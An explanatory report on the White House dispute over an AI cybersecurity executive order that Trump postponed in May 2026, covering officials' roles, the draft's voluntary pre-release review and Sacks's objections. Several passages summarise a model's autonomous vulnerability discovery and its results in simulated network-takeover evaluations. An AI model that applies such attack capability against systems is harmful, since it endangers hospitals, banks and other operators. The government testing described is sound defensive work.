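# The White House dispute over the AI executive order Trump called off in May 2026

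## The people, the draft order and the AI model behind it

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited technology executives were already flying in. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House "AI czar" until March, had telephoned Trump to object to the order. Trump told reporters that he had postponed it, and on 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article from September that the Hindustan Times also carried, reported that Sacks's call had blindsided and angered the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led cyberattacks on the banks. It also reported that senior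 officials had by then been meeting almost daily for months to plan guardrails.

### Who held which powers

Only the president can sign an executive order, so nobody else in the dispute could approve or veto one. The others' influence depended on who could reach Trump and whose department would carry out the order.

Sacks had shaped AI policy from inside the White House as a special government employee, a status that let him keep his private business but capped his service at 130 days, which ran out in late March. He then became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, alongside Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Reuters described the council as an advisory committee of industry and academic experts. It makes recommendations but has no authority over any agency, and Sacks himself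 said his new job was to advise the president, with no part in coordinating the government. He kept his direct access to Trump, which was enough to let him influence the dispute over the order in May.

As chief of staff, Wiles managed what reached the president's desk, a job that normally includes settling disputes between departments before an order gets there. Accounts differ on how involved she was in AI policy. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), reported in June that she had not typically taken part in it from day to day, though she had been receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector. After she had left the post, The Information, in *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. The two descriptions could both be accurate if Wiles took up AI in the spring. This matches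 Tech Brew's summary of a New York Times report, according to which Wiles and Bessent filled Sacks's role after he left, and people saw them as more hands-on and more concerned with security.

Bessent's department deals with banks and financial stability, and Axios noted that he had no direct oversight of AI model testing. His influence came partly from the trust of companies and operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals, banking), who saw him as "a sober actor", according to one of Axios's sources. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reported that he had also been meeting AI executives for weeks and expected to lead talks with China on AI rules.

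The fourth official, Sean Cairncross, was National Cyber Director, a White House post that advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government. WIRED describes him as a former Republican political operative. He and Bessent clashed. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, and described the result as a turf clash. But WIRED places both men in the group that Wiles led after 21 May to revive the order, so they seem to have wanted much the same thing while disagreeing about pace and authority.

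Three of these posts have since changed hands. Trump named the national intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, as AI czar in October, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Stephen Miller took over from Wiles on 9 November, according to Whisnant (2026) in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*. Cairncross was leaving by 20 November, when Matishak (2026) published *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

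### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive departments and agencies. It can set them deadlines, direct how they use powers they already hold and make them consult one another. It cannot place a new legal duty on a private company unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the authority to do so. The president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not provided. A later president can cancel an order by signing a new one, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office.

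The May draft stayed well within those limits. It gave instructions only to agencies and officials. Companies still had reason to care, because those agencies are also their customers and, in some cases, their regulators.

### The model that prompted the order

Plans for the order followed an announcement on 7 April 2026 by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The company had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

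Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos chained several flaws together to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

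Developers had already fixed those three, but Anthropic's security researchers wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found still had no patch. The tool was useful to defenders, but it looked so dangerous in April mainly because anyone else who obtained a similar model could find the same holes before they were fixed. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

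Anthropic was describing its own product, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good for business, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

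In mid-May, about a week before the planned signing, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new pace or a single jump.

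By then, the administration had spent a year removing AI rules. Weeks after Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with military uses, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. Mythos raised a problem that the case for light regulation had not dealt with, although it did not refute that case. A private company had built a product that could put other people's hospitals and banks at risk, and the company alone decided who got access. Officials also could not treat the problem as limited to one company. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities and that Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up.

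### From the April calls to the May correction

Vance was among the first to react. After a White House briefing on the new models, he held a call in April with the heads of the largest AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Bessent, Cairncross and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also joined. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), bases its account of the call on people familiar with it. Vance was worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, whose local governments could not handle such attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. The White House then put Cairncross in charge of the response to Mythos, and officials asked Anthropic to hold off on giving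 the model to more organisations.

Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos that month.

On Friday 17 April Bessent joined Wiles in a meeting with Amodei. The meeting was awkward to arrange because the government and Anthropic were fighting in court. The company had refused to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its models, insisting on limits for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a "supply chain risk". Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but that instruction was on hold during the case. According to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei*, both sides wanted to separate the Pentagon dispute from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government, and Treasury was among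 the agencies interested in getting Mythos. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he accepted that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here". The White House called the meeting productive, but one official complained to Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

By early May the New York Times was reporting that the White House might give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release. Some officials wanted the government only to see models early, without the power to block them. But on Wednesday 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates White House economic policy, compared the plan on Fox Business to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Companies can't sell a new drug without that approval, so the comparison implied that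 AI models would need a licence. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation, told the Journal that such an approach "would upend President Trump's current pro-growth AI policy".

Wiles publicly corrected Hassett on X. Posting from a new account, she said that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg reported in *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), and that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, a summary of Politico's reporting, dates the post to Thursday, but Bloomberg published its story before midnight on Wednesday, Washington time. Her post rejected Hassett's version but did not offer another. "There is no clarity," a senior technology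 lobbyist told Politico, adding that factions in the White House held different views of what should happen.

Wiles was the one reassuring the industry two weeks before the cancelled signing, which makes it hard to describe her as a regulator by instinct.

### What the May draft contained

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text of a leaked draft of the order, dated "May XX", from a source with knowledge of the negotiations. The copy prepared for Trump's signature may have differed in places.

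Most of the draft order dealt with the government's own computers. Within 30 days, the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems were to make cyber defence a priority. By the same deadline, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, was to issue binding directives to federal agencies. It was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Other clauses covered hiring, grants and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, consider this part hardly controversial because it amounts to a government defending itself. The administration was starting from a weaker position because it had cut CISA's funding and staff heavily.

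The draft also gave Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws so that teams did not interfere with each other, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The need was clear, since a single model had found thousands of unpatched flaws. The choice of Treasury was harder to explain, because CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually do this work. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked what "substantive expertise" the department had. Legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest the reason may be Bessent's outsized influence on AI policy after Mythos.

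The contested part was Section 3, on frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. It gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a process with several steps:

1. Officials would build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and set a threshold. A model above it would be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would make that decision after consulting others.
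2. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered.
3. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. They would get the model ahead of the public, so that operators of critical infrastructure could find and fix their weak points.

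The leaked draft set a maximum of 90 days between a developer giving the government a model and releasing it to trusted partners, with public release later still. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access* (2026), published a day before the planned signing, instead described a window of at least 90 days before public release. Under the leaked text, a developer that used all 90 days and then allowed its partners a month for repairs would launch about four months after first handing over the model. The draft set no length for the partner stage. The June order cut the government stage to 30 days.

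The fourth step of the draft would have given officials a formal say in who first received the strongest defensive tools. The White House was already involved informally. Anthropic had picked its own partners in April, and the White House had then pressed it not to add more. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, concede that the step would hand officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", which Wiles had said the administration would not do.

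Early government testing also predated the draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST at the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from August 2024, which MeriTalk reports it later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. So five leading developers had already agreed to testing when Trump was due to sign. The draft would have added a common threshold,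 a stated period and an organised route to the trusted partners. It would also have shifted influence from CAISI and NIST to Treasury and the White House chief of staff. Section 3 never mentions CAISI and gives the director of NIST only a consulting role, while Treasury comes first among the departments in charge and the chief of staff has a formal voice through the National Cyber Director. The order, which Sacks asked Trump not to sign, would therefore have given Bessent and Wiles standing roles in AI policy.

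Section 3 closed with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Legally, this clearly excluded the drug-style approval Hassett had described, but the disclaimer applied only to that section. A separate clause confirmed that agencies would have kept whatever powers other laws gave them, and the disclaimer would not have prevented a later order from making the process compulsory.

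## How the signing was called off on 21 May, and how well the account is supported

The May draft went from a scheduled signing ceremony to a postponement in less than a day. Within hours, reporters had pieced together much of what had happened, but nearly all their sources were anonymous, and the accounts differ on who had spoken to Trump before he decided. The Wall Street Journal's report, published almost four months later, mostly repeated what other outlets had published about the events of May, but it named Wiles and Bessent as two of the people Sacks had surprised.

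### The week of the signing

By the start of that week, officials had spent weeks negotiating the order's wording and had briefed the leading AI companies, and many people in Washington thought the order was settled, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kratsios and Cairncross also took care to brief Sacks, together with Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, whose office handles the papers that go to the president for signature.

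The names of the three officials come from the Washington Post, whose account also circulated under the title *Silicon override* (2026). One person told the Post that Sacks had said he could live with the order, though he pushed for a shorter review window. A senior White House official described Sacks to Politico as more supportive. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports the official's account that Sacks had taken part in a review of the text that week and had left officials with the impression that he was broadly content and would back it. Saying he could live with the order while still asking for a change was not a promise to defend it, so the officials may have counted on backing that Sacks never gave.

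Some companies wanted the same change. On Tuesday 19 May industry officials received a readout of the order. One of Politico's sources said the industry had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, and the NSA's final say over which models were covered partly met that request. But three people told Politico that industry officials also wanted to cut the review window from 90 days to 14, and the draft the Post saw still allowed up to 90. The industry was divided on this. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated its support.

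The White House sent its invitations on Wednesday, for a ceremony the next afternoon. They went to the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Late that night officials were still arguing about how much the order would burden the industry, a federal official told the Post. The senior official who spoke to Politico said Sacks began to raise concerns that same night, including a fear that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

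On Thursday morning Sacks called Trump. The same official said he did it "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and "derailed it". (It is unclear whether "his own staff" meant Trump's aides or Sacks's.) About three hours before the ceremony, the White House emailed the guests to apologise and promise "further details about a future date". Some were already on their way to Washington.

Trump said at an unrelated event in the Oval Office that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", the radio station WDBO reported. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* has the longest version of his remarks. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He then talked about the jobs AI was bringing and finished, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."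 He did not specify what he wanted changed, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), and the remarks Nextgov printed do not mention Sacks.

Over the next few days, several journalists wrote about the order as if it had been abandoned. But the federal official who spoke to the Post said it was not dead and that the White House would probably return to it, which it did.

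Officials had a process for working through disagreements about frontier AI, with weeks of drafting, a readout for industry and a briefing for the person most likely to object. It failed because Sacks, who no longer had any part in coordinating the government, could go around it by calling the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the episode that the administration had no reliable process, which is a broader criticism than the week's events support.

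### Who stopped the order

Politico, the Post, Axios, Semafor and Nextgov each cited their own unnamed sources. Much of the later coverage reused their work. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* quotes the Post's sentences about the briefing word for word and credits the newspaper. Kahn cites "press accounts" for Sacks's call, and Frazier and Rozenshtein repeat Politico's "unbeknownst to anybody" quotation. The many articles that mention the call rest on a handful of original reports. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody outside those newsrooms can tell whether the same few people spoke to more than one of them.

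Semafor attributed the cancellation to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks together. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), an AFP report, presented both the Politico and Post versions and added denials from Musk and Meta. The table lists the main explanations. Its last column is a judgement about motive and does not imply that any source lied.

| Explanation | Who reported it, and from whom | On the record | Who gains from this version |
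|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's call derailed the order | Cai and colleagues at Politico: a senior White House official, supported in part by two other people | Sacks did not respond to Politico | White House staff, who can blame an outsider for an embarrassing cancellation |
| Musk and Zuckerberg helped to persuade Trump | *Silicon override*: three people; Axios and Semafor: unnamed sources | Musk and Meta said the calls came after the decision | Supporters of the order, because the decision looks like a favour to rich allies |
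| Trump dislikes regulation | Axios: one source | Trump said he disliked parts of the order | Trump, who appears to have made up his own mind, and Sacks, who attracts less blame |
| Invited chief executives could not come | Nextgov: some of four people; Cai and colleagues: four people | Trump gave a different reason | The White House, because a scheduling problem implies no split over policy |

The accounts conflict most directly over when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump. Axios reported that both men, like Sacks, spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would put the calls before the announcement. One of the Post's sources placed them later. In that account, Trump decided on the postponement after hearing from Sacks and other industry leaders. He had phone calls with Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives that afternoon, and afterwards let his aides know that the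 order could not go ahead. Musk wrote on X that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what the order contained. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

Trump talked to reporters on Thursday morning, according to both Politico and Kahn, so a call that afternoon cannot have caused the postponement. The Post's detailed timeline therefore fits the two denials better than it fits the article's own opening, which says that last-minute calls with Sacks and industry leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump not to sign. The two executives could still have played a smaller role under that timeline. Trump may have postponed the order in the morning because of Sacks, then hardened his position in the afternoon after hearing from them. Musk's denial covers when he spoke to Trump and his knowledge of the order,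 but not what he told Trump about AI rules in general.

The timing Axios reported is the only specific evidence left that Musk and Zuckerberg influenced the original decision. Both had reasons to deny it, since their companies develop frontier models and would have come under the review. But White House aides could easily have contradicted a false statement about when the president took a call. The claim that the two men stopped the signing is so far unproven.

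The evidence for Sacks's role is much better. Politico, the Post, Axios and Semafor all include him among those who influenced Trump, and the Axios source who attributed the decision to Trump's own views added that Sacks "hated" the order too. According to Pigman, Sacks also said publicly, on his podcast that month, that requiring government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist". This shows that he held the view officials say he took to Trump, but it does not confirm the call.

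The claim that Sacks alone stopped the signing simplifies Politico's account. One of its sources said he was not the only obstacle and pointed to opposition from other industry leaders. Politico is also imprecise about when he objected: at one point the article says he raised objections with Trump "in the days before" the planned release, but in the senior official's more detailed version he started on Wednesday night and called on Thursday.

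Semafor's version casts doubt on the phrase "unbeknownst to anybody". Its sources said the industry's push worked because Musk and others appealed to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The sources said these included officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Kahn also mentions reported efforts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. If these reports are right, some people in the White House were less surprised than others. The council seems to have been divided, because its director, Hassett, had compared the plan to drug approval two weeks earlier.

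Trump's dislike of regulation probably explains why a single call could be enough. The source who told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" was an opponent of the order, and dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", using a hostile term for people who fear catastrophe from AI. But Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), published after he signed the June order, also reported that Trump himself had not been keen on the May draft. His dislike of regulation does not explain the timing, because he had let his staff arrange a ceremony for the draft and he signed a similar order 12 days later.

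Trump gave his approval on the night of Monday 1 June because he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day window, according to people quoted in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window. Sacks had asked for a shorter window when officials briefed him in May, and companies had also pressed for one. This sequence suggests that Trump objected less to a review itself than to one that Sacks and important companies opposed.

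The same sequence weakens the explanation about attendance. The invitations gave chief executives about a day's notice, and people familiar with the planning told Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send less senior executives. The reports describe people who could not come at short notice, not a boycott, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order. Nextgov published this explanation before it had Trump's remarks and added them later, so some of its sources may have given a reason they believed at the time, or one that avoided the argument over policy. If attendance had been the main problem, the White House could have chosen another day and kept the same text. The prospect of a photograph with deputies may still have made it easier for Trump to cancel.

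### What the Journal added in September

The Journal's "Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI" was out by the morning of 17 September, when two other outlets summarised it. According to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), the Journal's central claim about May is that Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order at the last minute, which blindsided and angered officials including Wiles and Bessent. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* adds that, according to the Journal, Sacks did this in a phone call. Both summaries mention the near-daily meetings and report that Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a smaller version of the order.

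The May coverage had already reported the call. Politico wrote on the evening of 21 May that Sacks had blindsided some of the White House staff involved, and the Post reported that the decision surprised many administration officials. Neither named Wiles or Bessent among them. The Journal's version agrees with Politico's about what Sacks did, which strengthens that account a little, although the two newspapers may have relied on some of the same sources.

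The two officials' support for the order was public well before September too. On 26 May, Insurance Journal named Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and Kratsios as involved in the effort. Three days later TechCentral.ie, summarising Politico, reported that senior White House officials placed Wiles and Bessent in a "middle camp" that wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, also published before Trump signed the June order, described Wiles's effort to revive the draft and placed Sacks on the other side. By the end of May, readers could have inferred that the cancellation went against what both officials wanted.

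Bessent's fear for the banks had also been public since his April meeting with Wall Street chief executives. Axios reported in June that Wiles, who was receptive to it, had helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, published almost three months before the Journal's story, Mueller (2026) traced part of Bessent's concern to the systems banks use to send one another money.

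On the events of 21 May, the Journal mainly added that Wiles and Bessent were the ones surprised, and that they were angry. Raw Story's summary attributes the Journal's details of internal discussions to people familiar with them, and quotes one unnamed "senior administration official" on the alarm that Mythos had caused. This sourcing is ordinary for a story about White House infighting, and the Journal's reporters would have had to satisfy their editors about it. But anger is harder to establish from outside than a phone call, and "people familiar" could include either someone who saw the anger in the room or an ally who described it afterwards.

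The claim is consistent with what Wiles and Bessent did next. Bessent had a great deal to lose from the cancellation, because the May draft would have given his department a standing role in AI policy. Wiles's anger, if the Journal is right about it, may have had little to do with AI. Her job was to manage what reached Trump's desk, and Sacks had bypassed her when the guests were already travelling. The report is therefore weak evidence that she had become a committed supporter of regulation by May, and her public reassurance to the industry two weeks earlier is evidence against it.

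"Blindsided" is also only partly accurate. The senior official told Politico that Sacks had begun raising concerns on Wednesday night, and the Post's federal official described a disagreement that was still going on late that evening, so at least some officials knew before Thursday that the order was in trouble. They seem not to have expected Sacks to take his objections straight to Trump, or Trump to act on them within hours. It is unclear whether anyone had warned Wiles or Bessent on Wednesday night.

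The summaries are sometimes less exact than the May reporting. Both say that Trump scrapped the order, though he said he had postponed it. Raw Story writes that the plan would have "subjected" models to extended government review, but omits that the review was voluntary. The Daily Beast writes that Cairncross "has since joined" Wiles and Bessent in pressing Trump for a stronger stance, but he had helped to draft the order and was in the group trying to revive it by the end of May.

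When the Journal published its account, it was most likely to help those who wanted stronger safeguards. Trump was publicly dismissing calls for tighter regulation, and The Daily Beast judged that Sacks's side appeared to be winning. The account made the defeat of the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary look illegitimate, because it described a former official with money in the industry overturning months of their work. The Daily Beast reinforced that impression by noting that Sacks still had financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive stakes in AI. But the story could also have helped the other side by showing Trump that two of his most senior officials were working almost every day on restrictions he had said he did not want.

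## Sacks's case against the order

The fullest account of what Sacks told Trump on 21 May comes from a White House official who blamed Sacks for derailing the order, so it may not present his arguments at their strongest. Sacks explained parts of his position in a post on X on 2 June and on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with other technology investors.

Sacks generally wants the government to leave AI companies alone. Metacast's *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026), the listing for an interview he gave three weeks before the call, calls this a "let them cook" philosophy. Kahn adds that Sacks sees the race with China as potentially existential and thinks any federal regulation will harm American innovation. Anyone with these views will dislike a government review of new models, but several of his objections to the May draft have force even for people who don't share them.

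### A voluntary review could turn into a licence

Sacks feared that the review would act as a de facto licensing regime, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. This could happen without any change in the law. If most of the leading companies handed over their models for review, government departments, which are large customers for AI, might start to prefer reviewed models. Banks and insurers might do the same, because a reviewed model is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A company that skipped the review would then risk losing contracts, and it would take the blame if an attacker misused its model. If an official asked it to wait another month, it could legally refuse, but it would face the same consequences.

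The administration had already given Sacks some evidence that officials might harden a voluntary scheme. It had pressed Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, although no order authorised this, and Kahn called the result "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Some of Sacks's former colleagues already wanted to go further. A source told Axios that Sacks secured a voluntary framework while others were pushing for a mandatory one, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) mentions earlier deliberations about making government approval compulsory.

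Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the drafters expected this objection and put a one-sentence disclaimer in the section on frontier models. The June order contains the same sentence, and Sacks relied on it when he endorsed that order. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he wrote that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime".

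That overstates what the clause does. Under it, nothing in the section shall "be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement, which is weaker than forbidding one. The clause also covers only mandatory requirements, and a de facto licence is not mandatory on paper. So the disclaimer addresses the fear that Treasury or the NSA would cite the order as legal authority to block a model, but it does nothing about pressure through contracts and phone calls. A clause that stopped agencies from penalising companies for staying out would have come closer to meeting Sacks's argument.

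Licensing was also probably not his only objection. Axios reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the disclaimer. The leaked May draft already contained it word for word, so they must have secured it before the cancelled signing or defended it afterwards. Either way, Sacks was content in June with a protection that the May draft had already included.

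### The cost of a 90-day wait

The review window shrank from 90 days to 30 between the two versions, and Sacks had raised the issue with Trump personally, according to Insurance Journal. He called the cut "a game changer" because it let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) carries the same statement.

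His remark implies that companies already spend about a month preparing a finished model for release, so a 30-day review can run alongside their own work. If so, the May draft would have delayed a participating company's release by up to 60 days per model, plus whatever time the trusted partners needed. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that this is a real drawback, since a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't. The delay would therefore have fallen on the most cooperative companies.

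AI companies' frequent small updates made the problem worse, because an update to a model above the draft's threshold would normally also score above it and could start another wait. If the threshold stayed fixed while models improved, ordinary new releases would eventually cross it too.

The drafters could answer that 90 days was a maximum, and that a developer could bring in a model still in development so that some of the review overlapped with its own testing. But reviews could easily have taken the full 90 days in practice, because reviewers have little reason to hurry. If they clear a model quickly and someone uses it in an attack, they will get the blame, while a slow review hurts the company.

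Sacks gave the best answer on updates, but only after the signing in June. He wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. He gave the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as an example of an update that would not count. This limit would remove most of the problem, but Sacks attributed it to the discussions he had joined and cited no clause in the order. An understanding among officials is less secure than a written exemption because their successors may read the threshold differently.

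The delay argument was a good one against the May draft, but officials could have addressed it by changing a number, without calling off the ceremony. The administration made few other substantive changes before Trump signed, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

### Queues, reviewers and allied governments

A long window would also have created a queue. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent the full 90 days in review, officials would have had about six models to test at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window. But Chilson was counting releases, and many of those models might have fallen below the threshold.

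Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model in such a queue. Kahn noted that CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber expertise of the security agencies. The May draft partly avoided this second problem by giving the NSA the final decision on which models were covered, but that raised the question of whether the NSA had the capacity to do this alongside its existing work. A company that agreed to wait would be relying on the government to use the time well, which the draft did not guarantee.

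Early access might also have made it harder to share models with allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had produced some of the best independent evidence about Mythos. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the American review under the June order as a period of exclusive access. If officials took that literally, British testers would have to wait until the review ended, and they would find it harder to compare their results with a classified American benchmark. A voluntary scheme does not oblige a company to refuse an ally, but the pressure on Anthropic over Mythos suggests that a company might hesitate to send a model abroad if the White House had asked it to hold back. Officials could have removed this objection with an explicit exception for close allies.

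### The race with China

Sacks told Trump that reviewing models before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China, according to two of the people who spoke to Cai and colleagues. Trump gave reporters much the same reason.

The argument depends on America's lead over China being small. Semafor described the lead as tenuous and said China was trying to end its dependence on Western chips. American companies use revenue from new models to buy computing power for the next ones. If a review delays each model by two months, that revenue arrives late, and foreign customers have longer to adopt a Chinese alternative that faced no such review. Semafor also reported that the industry was already worried about supply shortages and slow energy projects, so a review would have added to delays that companies could not control.

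The weak point in Sacks's case is that the draft order would have delayed the release of models, not research. A company could have kept training its next model while officials tested the last one. A fixed wait makes every model arrive later, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number a company produces in a year. The review might even have helped the United States in a military or intelligence contest, since American agencies would have seen new cyber capabilities months before anyone else outside the company.

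Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a credible review could speed up domestic adoption, because large companies may put off using new models if they cannot tell whether the models will expose them to serious risks. They concede that someone could sincerely judge the security benefit to be small compared with the cumulative harm of moving more slowly. None of the reports of the call includes an estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose in 90 days, and without one the argument supports a short review better than no review. Sacks seems to have reached the same view by June.

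### What a later administration could do

According to Kahn, Sacks feared that a future administration might easily make the voluntary review mandatory.

Sacks developed the idea on *All-In* on 29 May, eight days after the call. Shortform's summary of the episode, *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), reports his warning that an "FDA for AI" would gradually widen its definition of safety. He cited social media as a precedent. In his view, "trust and safety" work there began with protecting users, grew to cover disinformation and hate speech, and ended in censorship. A second summary, Recall's *Anthropic's Digital God, Pope vs AI, Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), adds psychological safety and microaggressions to the list but does not identify the speakers. Both summaries are paraphrases, and Shortform's gets the pope's name wrong, so they are better evidence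 of the general argument than of his exact words.

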